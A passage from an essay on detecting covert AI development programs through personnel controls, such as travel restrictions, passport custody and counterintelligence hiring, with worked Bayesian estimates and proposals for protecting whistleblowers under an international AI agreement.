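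Flerov had worked in the field, so he knew what normal publication looked like. The analysts of Iraq could recognize a chemical depot but had not studied enough ordinary depots for comparison.

### Treason arrests in Novosibirsk

Between June 2022 and April 2023, Russia's security service arrested three scientists from one institute in Novosibirsk on suspicion of treason. Anatoly Maslov, Alexander Shiplyuk and Valery Zvegintsev all specialized in hypersonic flight, which is faster than five times the speed of sound. Shiplyuk was the institute's director. In 2024 courts sentenced Maslov to 14 years in prison and Shiplyuk to 15.

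Colleagues protested in an open letter in May 2023. They wrote that the institute had checked the three scientists' articles and talks for secret material, and that they no longer understood how to do their jobs. Reuters reported that investigators suspected Shiplyuk of passing on secrets at a conference in China in 2017, and that he maintained the information was freely available online.

President Vladimir Putin had already boasted about Russia's hypersonic weapons in a March 2018 speech, so the arrests did not reveal that the country was developing them. But they brought worldwide news coverage to an institute that few people outside the field had heard of, and they identified three of its leading specialists by name. A foreign intelligence officer looking for people with a grievance could also have learned from the letter that many of the specialists' colleagues were frightened and angry.

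A refused travel request may be known only to the applicant and the official who refused it, but an arrest is hard to hide because families, lawyers and colleagues learn of it. Even so, an arrest does not reliably show that someone's work was secret. Defense lawyers in Russian treason cases argue that investigators pick scientists with foreign contacts because they are easy to accuse. Treason cases have also become much more common since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and most of the defendants are not weapons scientists.

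### How common the controls are

In October 2024 the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities were collecting the passports of schoolteachers and other public employees, and that teachers needed permission to go abroad. Its reporters had spoken to more than a dozen of these employees and seen notices from education bureaus in several cities. Primary schools are unlikely places to hide strategic AI programs, and 吳 mentions older restrictions on nuclear scientists, university researchers and managers of state enterprises. Because such controls are so widespread, passport custody is weak evidence of secret work at any public employer in China.

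For DeepSeek, the relevant base rate is how often private technology companies hold their employees' passports, which no survey has measured. The practice is probably much rarer at such companies than in schools and ministries, which would make it stronger evidence of a secret program. But a nervous executive in a country where many employers already hold passports might copy the practice without having a secret program to protect.

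Democracies also restrict chip engineers. In 2022, Taiwan's legislature required people who work on certain core technologies with government funding to get approval before visiting mainland China. The requirement can last three years after they leave the job, and violators face fines of 2 million to 10 million Taiwan dollars (roughly $65,000 to $330,000). The government's list of core technologies, published in December 2023, includes advanced chip manufacturing.

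South Korea relies more on monitoring. Under a law in force since August 2022, companies with strategic technologies can have key engineers officially designated. If a company fears that one of these engineers will take technology abroad, it can ask the government for that person's travel records. In 2021, the trade ministry had announced plans for a database of such engineers.

The Taiwanese and South Korean governments mainly want to stop Chinese competitors from acquiring their companies' technology and staff. TSMC and Samsung openly make advanced chips, and the controls protect how they do it. Both governments' rules are also public, so an observer can read whom they cover, whereas the Chinese approval requirement for AI staff has no published text.

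These examples show that governments and employers in several political systems have restricted travel to protect trade secrets or keep talent, but the examples do not provide an exact base rate for AI companies. An analyst who assumes that only one in 20 organizations without a sensitive program would restrict travel should have a good reason.

### Two updates from the same starting point

Suppose an analyst gives a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that an organization runs a secret AI program, and then learns of one of two controls. All the percentages are invented.

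| | Control that is common everywhere | Sudden control on a few people |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations with a secret program that have it | 90% | 30% |
| Comparable organizations without one that have it | 60% | 5% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.5 | 6 |
| Chance of a program if the control is present | 14% | 40% |
| Chance of a program if the control is absent | 3% | 8% |

The common control hardly changes the estimate because most innocent organizations have it too. The sudden control raises the estimate to 40% because hardly any innocent organization would use it, even though most secret programs in this example would not use it either.

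In the last row, learning that an organization lacks the common control lowers the estimate to 3%, a much bigger change in the odds than learning that it has the control. An AI company that lets all its researchers travel, publish and change jobs freely is therefore giving real evidence that it has no secret program, but only if such a program would still need human researchers.

An analyst usually learns of a control from a news report, which may be wrong. Suppose journalists would report the sudden control half the time if it existed and would mistakenly report it 2% of the time if it did not. The probability of a report is then 16.4% if there is a program (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.02) and 4.4% if there is not (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.02). The ratio of these probabilities is about 3.7, compared with 6 when the analyst knows of the control directly, so the estimate rises only to 29%. False reports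 weaken the evidence most when the control is rare, because they then make up a larger share of all reports.

The timing of a control adds to the evidence only when no public event explains it. The reported passport custody at DeepSeek looks sudden and selective, but R1's success had also given every rival a reason to poach the company's engineers. If 20% of companies without a sensitive program would take passports in that position, rather than 5%, the likelihood ratio drops to 1.5 and the estimate to 14%.

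### Controls that arrive together

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of controls that share a cause can badly inflate an estimate. Suppose passport custody and a ban on foreign conferences each have a likelihood ratio of 3 on their own. An analyst who multiplies them gets 9, which raises an estimate of 10% to 50%.

The correct second ratio compares only organizations that hold passports. Suppose that among them, 90% of those with a secret program and 60% of those without one also ban conferences. The second ratio is then 1.5, the combined ratio is 4.5, and the estimate rises to 33%. If the two controls always occurred together, the second would add nothing and the estimate would stay at 25%.

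Most of the reported Chinese controls could be stages of a single policy. An official who decided in 2025 that AI experts were important to the country could have first asked them to report their travel, then required approval, and later extended the requirement to their families. An observer who counted each stage as separate evidence of a secret program would become too confident, because one official's opinion could explain them all.

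Evidence is stronger when it comes from separate causes. Travel approvals and an unexplained demand for electricity are less likely to come from the same decision, though a state hiding a program may order both the travel controls and the facility that uses the electricity.

A manager can also disguise a selective control by applying it more broadly. Suppose a company has 1,000 engineers, 40 of whom work on a hidden project. If the company holds only those 40 passports, anyone who obtains the list knows who is on the project. If it holds all 1,000, the list does not reveal who is on the project, because 96% of the people on it know nothing about it. The broader policy annoys the other 960 engineers and makes recruitment harder. A general order to improve security would have the same effect, even if the company did not plan the disguise.

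Officials can still apply broad rules selectively. Two engineers may fill in the same travel form, and only one may get permission. A verifier would therefore learn more from refusals than from the rule, but officials don't publish them. Conference organizers may notice some refusals, and so may foreign employers whose recruits never arrive.

### Signs to look for at AI companies

An observer can judge an indicator by who can see it, how narrowly it applies to particular people or subjects, and whether its timing has an ordinary explanation.

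| Indicator | Visibility | Selectivity | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing conference speakers | Good, from public programs | High if senior authors stay home while junior co-authors travel | More telling if several stop at once, with no visa problem or new travel rule |
| Halted publication | Good | High if a lab drops one subject and keeps publishing on others | Less telling just before a product launch |
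| Departing foreign staff | Partial, from professional profiles | High if only one team loses them | Weak after a change in immigration or export rules |
| Clearance requirements | Partial, because recruiters can approach people privately | High if researchers need clearances, low if only security staff do | More telling if the company has announced no government contract |
| Insider-risk job advertisements | Good | Low, because investigators usually cover the whole company | Weak after a spy scandal |

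*Publication.* Commercial reasons have led AI companies to publish less. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, its training data and the computing power used, citing competition and safety. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some strategic papers for six months. A general decline in publishing is therefore a poor indicator of a sensitive program, while a gap in one promising subject would be closer to what Flerov found. DeepSeek has shown less secrecy than its travel rules might suggest. In September 2025, six months after the reports about passports, it was still willing to publish an account of R1, its best-known work, in *Nature*.

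The International Atomic Energy Agency systematically reads open scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work, and Scher thinks a verifier could do the same for AI. But an agreement to restrict AI research would make gaps in the literature much harder to interpret. Law-abiding researchers would stop publishing on banned subjects, and even permitted papers might appear late, because one of Scher's 28 verification mechanisms is a review before publication. Every laboratory's publication record would then have gaps somewhat like those in American physics journals in 1942.

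A verifier would have to track individual researchers. Someone who obeys the agreement will usually be found teaching, working for another employer or publishing on another subject. A leading specialist who stops publishing and has no visible new job deserves a closer look, though they may have retired, fallen ill or joined a company that publishes nothing.

Scher also suggests that inspectors could oversee monitoring software on the work devices of researchers at high-risk organizations. Under such an agreement, monitoring staff would be part of compliance, so an inspector might be more worried if it were missing.

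Many researchers miss conferences because they cannot get a visa. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, added a second site in Mexico City in 2025 partly for this reason. An observer should therefore compare attendance at conferences in several countries. Trouble with the American consulate may explain why a Chinese researcher missed a meeting in San Diego, but not why the same researcher also missed one in Singapore. The comparison should also cover several years, because senior researchers often send a student to present a paper.

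*Foreign staff.* In June 2026, Anthropic's foreign employees briefly needed a license to use its newest models because of an export order. If some of them had left, an outsider might have mistaken a dispute over a commercial product for the start of a secret program. The continued presence of foreign staff is also weak evidence against a secret program, since the Manhattan Project depended on refugees and a British team.

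A US clearance requirement is more direct evidence of secrecy than the other indicators. If an advertisement for AI researchers required a clearance, some of the work would almost certainly be classified, but it could be as ordinary as adapting a commercial model for military computers. Several American AI companies have announced defense contracts. A clearance requirement for a security investigator is even weaker evidence of a sensitive program. *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (苗, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked for a clearance in an advertisement for a senior investigator, who might need it only to read government information about foreign spies.

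### Counting the spy catchers

Job advertisements can reveal plans that a company keeps quiet about. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) analyzes open roles at leading AI companies and gives the example of an advertisement for a camera software engineer, which suggests a device with a camera. Advertisements for people who monitor staff are just as easy to find. OpenAI's advertisement for an *Insider Risk Detection Engineer* describes a job that includes designing detection rules, automated responses and indicators of insider threats.

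The most widely repeated figures on such hiring come from one dataset. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, reports that Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence functions so far in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI's count rose from nine in 2025 to 22 in 2026, and Nvidia's was 16. Ma took the numbers from a November 12 article by Reuters, which had compiled them from data by Revelio Labs, a workforce data company.

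苗 gives the same counts and also credits Revelio Labs, so this article does not independently confirm them. The Chinese word it uses can refer to recruitment in general, including advertisements, whereas Ma writes that the companies hired these people. The article's summary also dates Anthropic's figure of nine to 2023, while its main text, like Ma, gives 2024. An observer who found the articles separately might think that three news outlets had each measured the trend.

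The category is also broad. 苗 describes jobs at Anthropic for engineers who track foreign hacking groups and for investigators who look into the company's own staff. Only the investigator jobs are a personnel control, and the published totals do not separate the two.

Even if all 33 hires watched employees, they would be weak evidence of a secret program. Anthropic's and OpenAI's counts both grew by a factor of 2.4 between 2025 and 2026, which suggests a cause that affected the whole industry, such as fear of espionage or rapid expansion. Neither article compares the counts with the companies' total staff, and a company that doubles its overall hiring will probably hire more investigators too.

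Recent scandals explain less of the increase than they seem to. An OpenAI engineer was arrested over a hidden recorder in October 2026. In November, a chip company's chief executive lost his job after admitting to an affair with a woman whom US officials suspect of spying for China, though China denies this. Reuters published the counts within days of that admission, so most of the hiring must have happened earlier. The scandals will matter more for future counts, because every AI company now has a public reason to hire investigators.

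Companies also have reasons to publicize their controls, because investors and government customers want to hear about them. Constantin reports that Anthropic told the Financial Times it runs strict personnel vetting and insider-risk monitoring, in an article that appeared a week after the company's stock market listing. A manager with a secret program might prefer to transfer trusted investigators from another department, and then no job advertisement would appear.

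Advertisements for jobs unrelated to security might be more useful. If a company advertised for cooling technicians in a town where it had declared no data center, a verifier could visit the town to look for one.

### Valued, secret or forbidden

Strict personnel controls are good evidence that someone values the work highly, weaker evidence that it is secret, and very weak evidence that it breaks a rule.

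Of 100 AI organizations that have just imposed a sudden control on a few researchers, probably nearly all value what those researchers know, and by the earlier calculation about 40 have a secret program. If an international agreement restricts AI development and a quarter of secret programs break it, only 10 of the 100 organizations are breaking the agreement. An accusation based on the control alone would then be wrong nine times out of ten.

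The Manhattan Project and Biopreparat both screened their staff, divided up the work and restricted travel. The Manhattan Project broke no treaty, but Biopreparat violated the Biological Weapons Convention from the start. An outsider who knew only about the personnel controls could not have told which program was violating a treaty.

No international agreement yet bans the kind of AI research that Chinese or American companies do, so an analyst can seldom reach the third conclusion. China's reported travel controls strongly suggest that officials value certain AI experts. If some of those experts hold classified posts under the State Secrets Law, their work is also at least partly secret, but the controls don't show what the secret is.

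A control may still be a good reason to investigate, because an investigation does far less harm than a false accusation. If the probability of a sensitive program is 40%, an inspector might ask for a site visit or study the company's electricity use.

DeepSeek's controls also did not stop people around the company from talking about them. The Information's five sources in 2025 may have been employees, former employees, investors or recruiters. People may complain about a confiscated passport more readily than they would reveal a hidden project, since the punishment for revealing a project could be much worse. But some of these sources might have heard rumors of a project, and they evidently knew how to reach a journalist.

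This changes how the two kinds of evidence combine. Suppose a sudden control has raised the estimated probability of a secret program to 40%, and no insider has mentioned one. If the controls leave only a 2.5% chance of hearing about such a program from an insider, as in the earlier worked example, silence lowers the estimate to just over 39%. If leaks about the company's other affairs suggest that the chance is 20%, silence lowers it to 35%.

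## Keeping a way for insiders to report

An agreement on AI could not sensibly ban personnel controls, because honest companies need them to prevent theft. It could require governments to make exceptions to them so that someone who knows of a violation can still tell the verifier. Scher ranks whistleblowers first among eight ways to find or prevent covert AI projects, though the ranking is informal. But an engineer who is on camera all day, has surrendered a passport and fears for relatives needs more than a hotline, because each of these controls needs its own remedy.

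| What keeps insiders quiet | What an agreement could require | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Routine private visits to the verifier | The state influences who goes |
| Compartmentalization | Letting staff check their employer's declarations | Perhaps only accomplices can spot the false figures |
| Relatives held at home | Asylum for the whole family | The family still has to cross the border |
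| Prior approval and passport custody | A right to travel for listed staff | People on a secret project may not be on the list |
| Loyalty, and screening for it | A legal duty to report violations | Staff may not believe their government means it |
| Fear of losing a career | Rewards and protection from dismissal | Money may attract false reports |

### Protected visits

Baker and colleagues propose that employees talk to the verifier in person, inside a building that the verifier guards. If only people with something to report went there, a security officer across the street could write down their names. The agreement would therefore oblige the monitored state to send staff regularly, whether or not they had anything to say. The scheme would work roughly like this:

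1. The state sends relevant employees, in turn, to an office near their workplace.
2. The verifier checks that they are who they claim to be, using publication records, social media and questions that someone in that job should be able to answer.
3. Every visitor stays for the same length of time, so a long conversation does not stand out.
4. The verifier asks only questions that both sides have agreed on. A visitor may describe a suspected violation in general terms and say where to look, but may not hand over models, data or code.
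5. The visitor reads the employer's declarations on a computer, such as its training code or how it divided computing power among projects, and checks the parts that concern their own work. An official from each side supervises, but neither can see the screen or keyboard.
6. The verifier takes a cryptographic hash of the declarations, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. This confirms that the staff saw the same version that the state declared elsewhere.

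Suppose 100 employees visit in March and one of them reports a hidden data center. The security office has seen 100 people spend half an hour in the building, so it has 100 suspects. But if inspectors drive straight to the data center in April, the office can guess that someone talked in March, and perhaps only six of the March visitors knew the address. The verifier could protect the source by waiting for a few more rounds of visits or by also inspecting several other sites. If it waits, though, a fast program might finish in the meantime.

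The visitors must also be unable to prove that they said nothing. Otherwise the state could order every visitor to carry a hidden recorder and suspect anyone who returned without a recording. Secret ballots work on the same principle, since nobody can reliably punish a vote that the voter cannot prove. So the verifier would have to search every visitor for devices, and one missed recorder could expose someone.

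### Loyal staff and substitutes

A state that is breaking the agreement will try not to send anyone likely to talk. It could leave insiders off the staff list, send only the most loyal ones, or have other people impersonate them. Baker and colleagues point out that the impostors could themselves report the deception. Each impostor is one more person who knows the state is lying, but the state can choose its impostors from the security service.

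Large companies make it easier to leave people out. The chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000 employees, too many for regular visits, so the verifier has to settle for the most relevant ones, and the state can dispute who those are. Baker and colleagues suggest that employees who aren't closely watched might report through ordinary anonymous internet tools instead. That could suit many builders and suppliers.

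In the earlier example of 100 controlled insiders, a willing insider had a 5% chance of reaching the verifier. The table assumes that visits raise this chance to 50% for everyone who attends. Like the other inputs, the 50% figure is invented.

| Situation | Expected reports in two years | Chance of at least one | Chance the program exists, after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No visits | 0.025 | 2.5% | 19.6% |
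| All 100 insiders visit | 0.25 | 22% | 16.3% |
| Only 20 visit | 0.07 | 6.8% | 18.9% |
| All 100 visit, and willingness to report doubles | 0.5 | 39% | 13.2% |

The third row applies only if the 20 visitors are as willing to report as the other 80. If the state picks 20 who would never report, the chance drops to 2% and the visits achieve nothing.

The verifier should therefore choose the visitors, drawing names at random from a list it has compiled partly from its own sources. It would then have reason to ask about a specialist who is ill on the day of every visit. Checking declarations also adds possible informants. If another 100 employees could each spot a false figure, and were as willing and able to report it, the expected number of reports would double, as in the last row.

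### Asylum for the whole family

An insider who reports needs asylum only if the security office identifies them, but then they and their relatives need it quickly. Ken Alibek, for example, went back to Moscow for his family in 1992.

Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, governments would offer asylum or humanitarian protection to whistleblowers and their families, issue safe-conduct travel documents and arrange transit. Its commentary cites two American precedents. A 1949 law allowed the admission of up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law provided up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union. Asylum under the 1951 Refugee Convention depends on a well-founded fear of persecution, so governments might have to amend or supplement the convention to make clear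 that AI whistleblowers qualify.

These laws let people into a country but could not help them leave the one they were in. In *Arms Control Procedure*, Portnoy (1971) found it difficult to imagine how anyone could protect an informer's right to travel against a hostile government. A safe-conduct document helps only if the officer at the border respects it. Leo Szilard had suggested offices where an informer could walk in with their family, make a statement and receive asylum. The verifier's building could serve this purpose, but the family might be unable to leave it. The Chinese astrophysicist Fang Lizhi and his wife took refuge in the American embassy in Beijing in June 1989, and China did not let them leave until just over a year later.

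An insider who entered the building with children and suitcases would also reveal to the state that they had reported, so asylum at home is best kept for emergencies. Asylum is much easier to offer to people already abroad, such as an emigrant with an expiring visa, especially if their relatives have left too.

### Rewards

The usual model for paying whistleblowers is the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. It gives them 10% to 30% of the money it collects in penalties, and Scher puts the total paid since 2010 at more than $2 billion.

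A treaty inspectorate collects no fines, so rewards for informers would need another source of money. Szilard proposed in 1961 that the accused government pay the informer $1 million, tax-free, and get it back if the information proved wrong. A government hiding a program would probably refuse to pay. A fund that every treaty member pays into beforehand would be more dependable.

A reward for reporting would have to be large to make up for what an AI researcher could lose. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

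The draft treaty does not offer payment to insiders who report violations. The concern in its commentary about paying citizens to defect is reasonable, since a foreign intelligence service could recruit an engineer and coach them to claim the reward. Rewards would look less like bribes if they came from a common fund, had the same terms for reports about any member, and were paid only for violations that inspectors confirm. Requiring confirmation would also discourage people from inventing stories for money.

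Even so, rewards are probably less useful than visits or asylum, since most well-known whistleblowers seem to have acted for moral reasons. Compensation for lost pay would help such people, and governments might object to it less than to rewards.

### A right to travel for listed staff

The draft treaty forbids "restriction of movement" as retaliation against someone who has reported a violation. It does not forbid a general rule that already kept everyone on the project from traveling. An agreement would also have to ban holding the passports of named staff, their spouses and their children, and requiring them to get prior approval for travel.

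A verifier could easily test such a ban by inviting ten listed people, chosen at random, to a meeting abroad and seeing how many came. If four came and the other six gave no good reason for their absence, the verifier could ask to speak to those six in their home country.

Governments would object that the list tells foreign recruiters whom to hire. The verifier could keep the list confidential, but states would have to trust the verifier not to leak it. An exemption for AI staff would also conflict with existing secrecy rules, including China's requirement that people in classified posts get approval before going abroad. Neither China nor the United States is likely to give up control over the travel of people who know military secrets. A state could also leave the staff of a hidden project off the list.

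A weaker rule might be easier to negotiate. Governments could keep prior approval but decide within, say, 30 days, give written reasons for refusals and tell the verifier how many requests they refused. This would not get a determined objector out of the country, but it would give the verifier refusal figures, which outsiders currently lack for Chinese AI staff.

### Citizens' reporting

Arms control researchers were looking for ways to get reports from insiders by the late 1950s. In 1960, RAND's *Psychological inspection* proposed seeking arms control violations "in people, not in places." Melman (1958), in *Inspection for Disarmament*, called a similar idea "inspection by the people." Citizens would have a duty to report secret weapons work to an international inspectorate, which would protect them and could help them move to another country. The inspectorate would get radio and television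 time to explain what to look for. It would also constantly mail itself test letters from around the country, and missing or opened letters would show that someone was interfering with the mail.

Sending test letters would still be a cheap way to find out whether a government blocks messages, but not whether it can identify the senders. Being identified matters more to an engineer whose street is full of cameras.

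Melman reported a poll in six countries on whether people would report someone they knew to be secretly making forbidden weapons. The share who said yes ranged from 50% in Britain to 83% in Japan. Among scientists and engineers it was 84%, compared with 69% among everyone else (Rotblat 1993, *Societal Verification*). But the question referred only to "someone" in the country, not to the respondent's own government or employer, and respondents risked nothing by saying yes. Melman argued that even half the stated support would be a great help. He also doubted that such reporting would achieve much in the Soviet Union, where people could not safely criticize the government.

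Joseph Rotblat, who had left Los Alamos in 1944, revived the idea after the Cold War for a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons. He wanted every member state to make reporting violations a right and a duty under national law, so that telling the inspectorate would no longer be treason. Lewis Bohn, an earlier advocate, proposed making it a crime to keep a violation secret and treating a government's failure to publicize that law as a major violation. Outsiders could check whether a government had publicized the law without having to find any weapons. Similarly, if a government signed an AI agreement but never told its engineers where to report violations, the verifier would have an early warning.

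Most of the objections concern loyalty. Rotblat accepted that reporting on colleagues feels like spying, and hoped that people would come to feel loyal to humanity as well as to their country. Portnoy expected that people who received contradictory messages from their government would do nothing, particularly if changed circumstances seemed to justify the violation. Clear orders from leaders might help. In 1973 the director of the CIA, James Schlesinger, ordered all employees to report any activities outside the agency's legal charter, and Scher suggests that leaders could give a similar order about banned AI research. Such an order would do little if the leader who gave it had also approved the secret program.

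False reports were the other main worry. Portnoy feared that a government could flood the inspectorate with them to hide a real one. As evidence that screening can work, he cited the European Commission on Human Rights, which by 1970 had rejected about 95% of more than 4,600 applications without needing to question the government concerned. Rotblat would have ignored anonymous reports. The draft AI treaty allows them, which is safer for informants but makes their reports harder to judge. Protected visits can avoid this problem because the verifier knows who is speaking but the state does not.

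The draft treaty could expose whistleblowers to the governments whose programs they report. It requires the coalition's technical body to protect whistleblowers' identities and disclose them only when strictly necessary, but another paragraph requires the body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. If a Chinese engineer reported a Chinese program, the body would have to pass the report to Beijing, and an American engineer would face the same problem with Washington. Negotiators would have to exempt whistleblowers' reports from the sharing rule, since the details alone could identify the source.

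Acting on the report could also be difficult. The draft requires its Executive Council to reach consensus before a challenge inspection, and the United States and China are the council's first members. Under this rule, either country could block an inspection of itself.

### Whistleblower law for American AI staff

AI employees in the United States already have some protection, mainly under California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and applies to companies that train the most advanced models. Those companies may not use contracts or retaliation to stop a "covered employee" from telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a catastrophic risk. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* sets the threshold at a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single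 incident.

SB 53 covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. An engineer who sets up chips for a secret training run might not qualify. Other employees who report violations of the law can still rely on an older section of the labor code, as FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* shows. SB 53's protections also apply only to people whose employment contracts come under California law, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

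Congress has been considering wider protection. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but LegisLetter's *S. 1792* shows that the bill was still in its first Senate committee in June 2026. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical language as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. In August, Sayidali and colleagues still described the measures as proposals.

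The bill would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. This threshold is much lower than California's. An employee who suffers retaliation could get their job back with double back pay, and the amendment extends protection to contractors. A separate proposal, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions. But Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the act would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, which might affect parts of SB 53.

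These measures could encourage more people at commercial companies to speak up, including safety researchers worried by the dismissals at OpenAI. They would help a treaty verifier less. SB 53's list of protected recipients does not include a foreign or international inspectorate. If the federal government ran the secret program, an employee who reported to a federal authority might be informing the people responsible, and one who gave classified details to California's attorney general could break federal secrecy law. An AI agreement would have to add the inspectorate to the list of lawful recipients and make violations illegal under domestic law. Ordinary laws that protect people who report crimes could then also apply.

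### When governments say their secrecy is legitimate

A government could reply that it has good reasons to keep foreign inspectors away from its engineers. Some inspectors may work for a rival's intelligence service, and regular visits would introduce them to the people they want to recruit. Engineers could also give away valuable training methods in conversation.

Melman gave less weight to commercial secrets, arguing that a company leads its industry through its ability to produce new knowledge rather than by holding particular information. That is less reassuring in AI, where a rival that learns one good method can save months of work. A better answer is to limit the verifier's questions to how many chips a company has, where they are and whether they have been used for undeclared work. The verifier does not need to know how the company's best model learns.

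The government also needs a way to detect inspectors who go beyond the agreed questions. Scher suggests that a researcher's home country could oversee interviews to prevent misconduct, but few people would report their government with one of its officials listening. Baker and colleagues would let the government learn from its employees whether an inspector had pressed them for secrets. If those conversations are compulsory, they become interrogations about who told the inspector what. Employees could instead complain voluntarily, and inspectors from two rival countries could conduct each visit together, so that neither could easily recruit an employee unnoticed.

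A secret military project that the agreement allows is harder to accommodate, because staff who cannot tell whether it breaks the rules may reveal it by mistake. A simple physical limit would help, because a technician can count chips without knowing what they are for. The draft treaty sets such a limit by banning anyone from keeping chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities.

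Some honest governments would still refuse protected visits. Suppose 80% of governments with a forbidden program would refuse, and 50% of those without one. A refusal would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.6. If the estimated probability that a government had a forbidden program was 20%, a refusal would raise it to 29%, which is too small an increase to justify an accusation. Acceptance would have a ratio of 0.4 and lower the probability from 20% to 9%, even before a visit took place. This gives honest governments a reason to accept, although the effect would shrink if violators realized they could agree to the visits and send only loyal staff.
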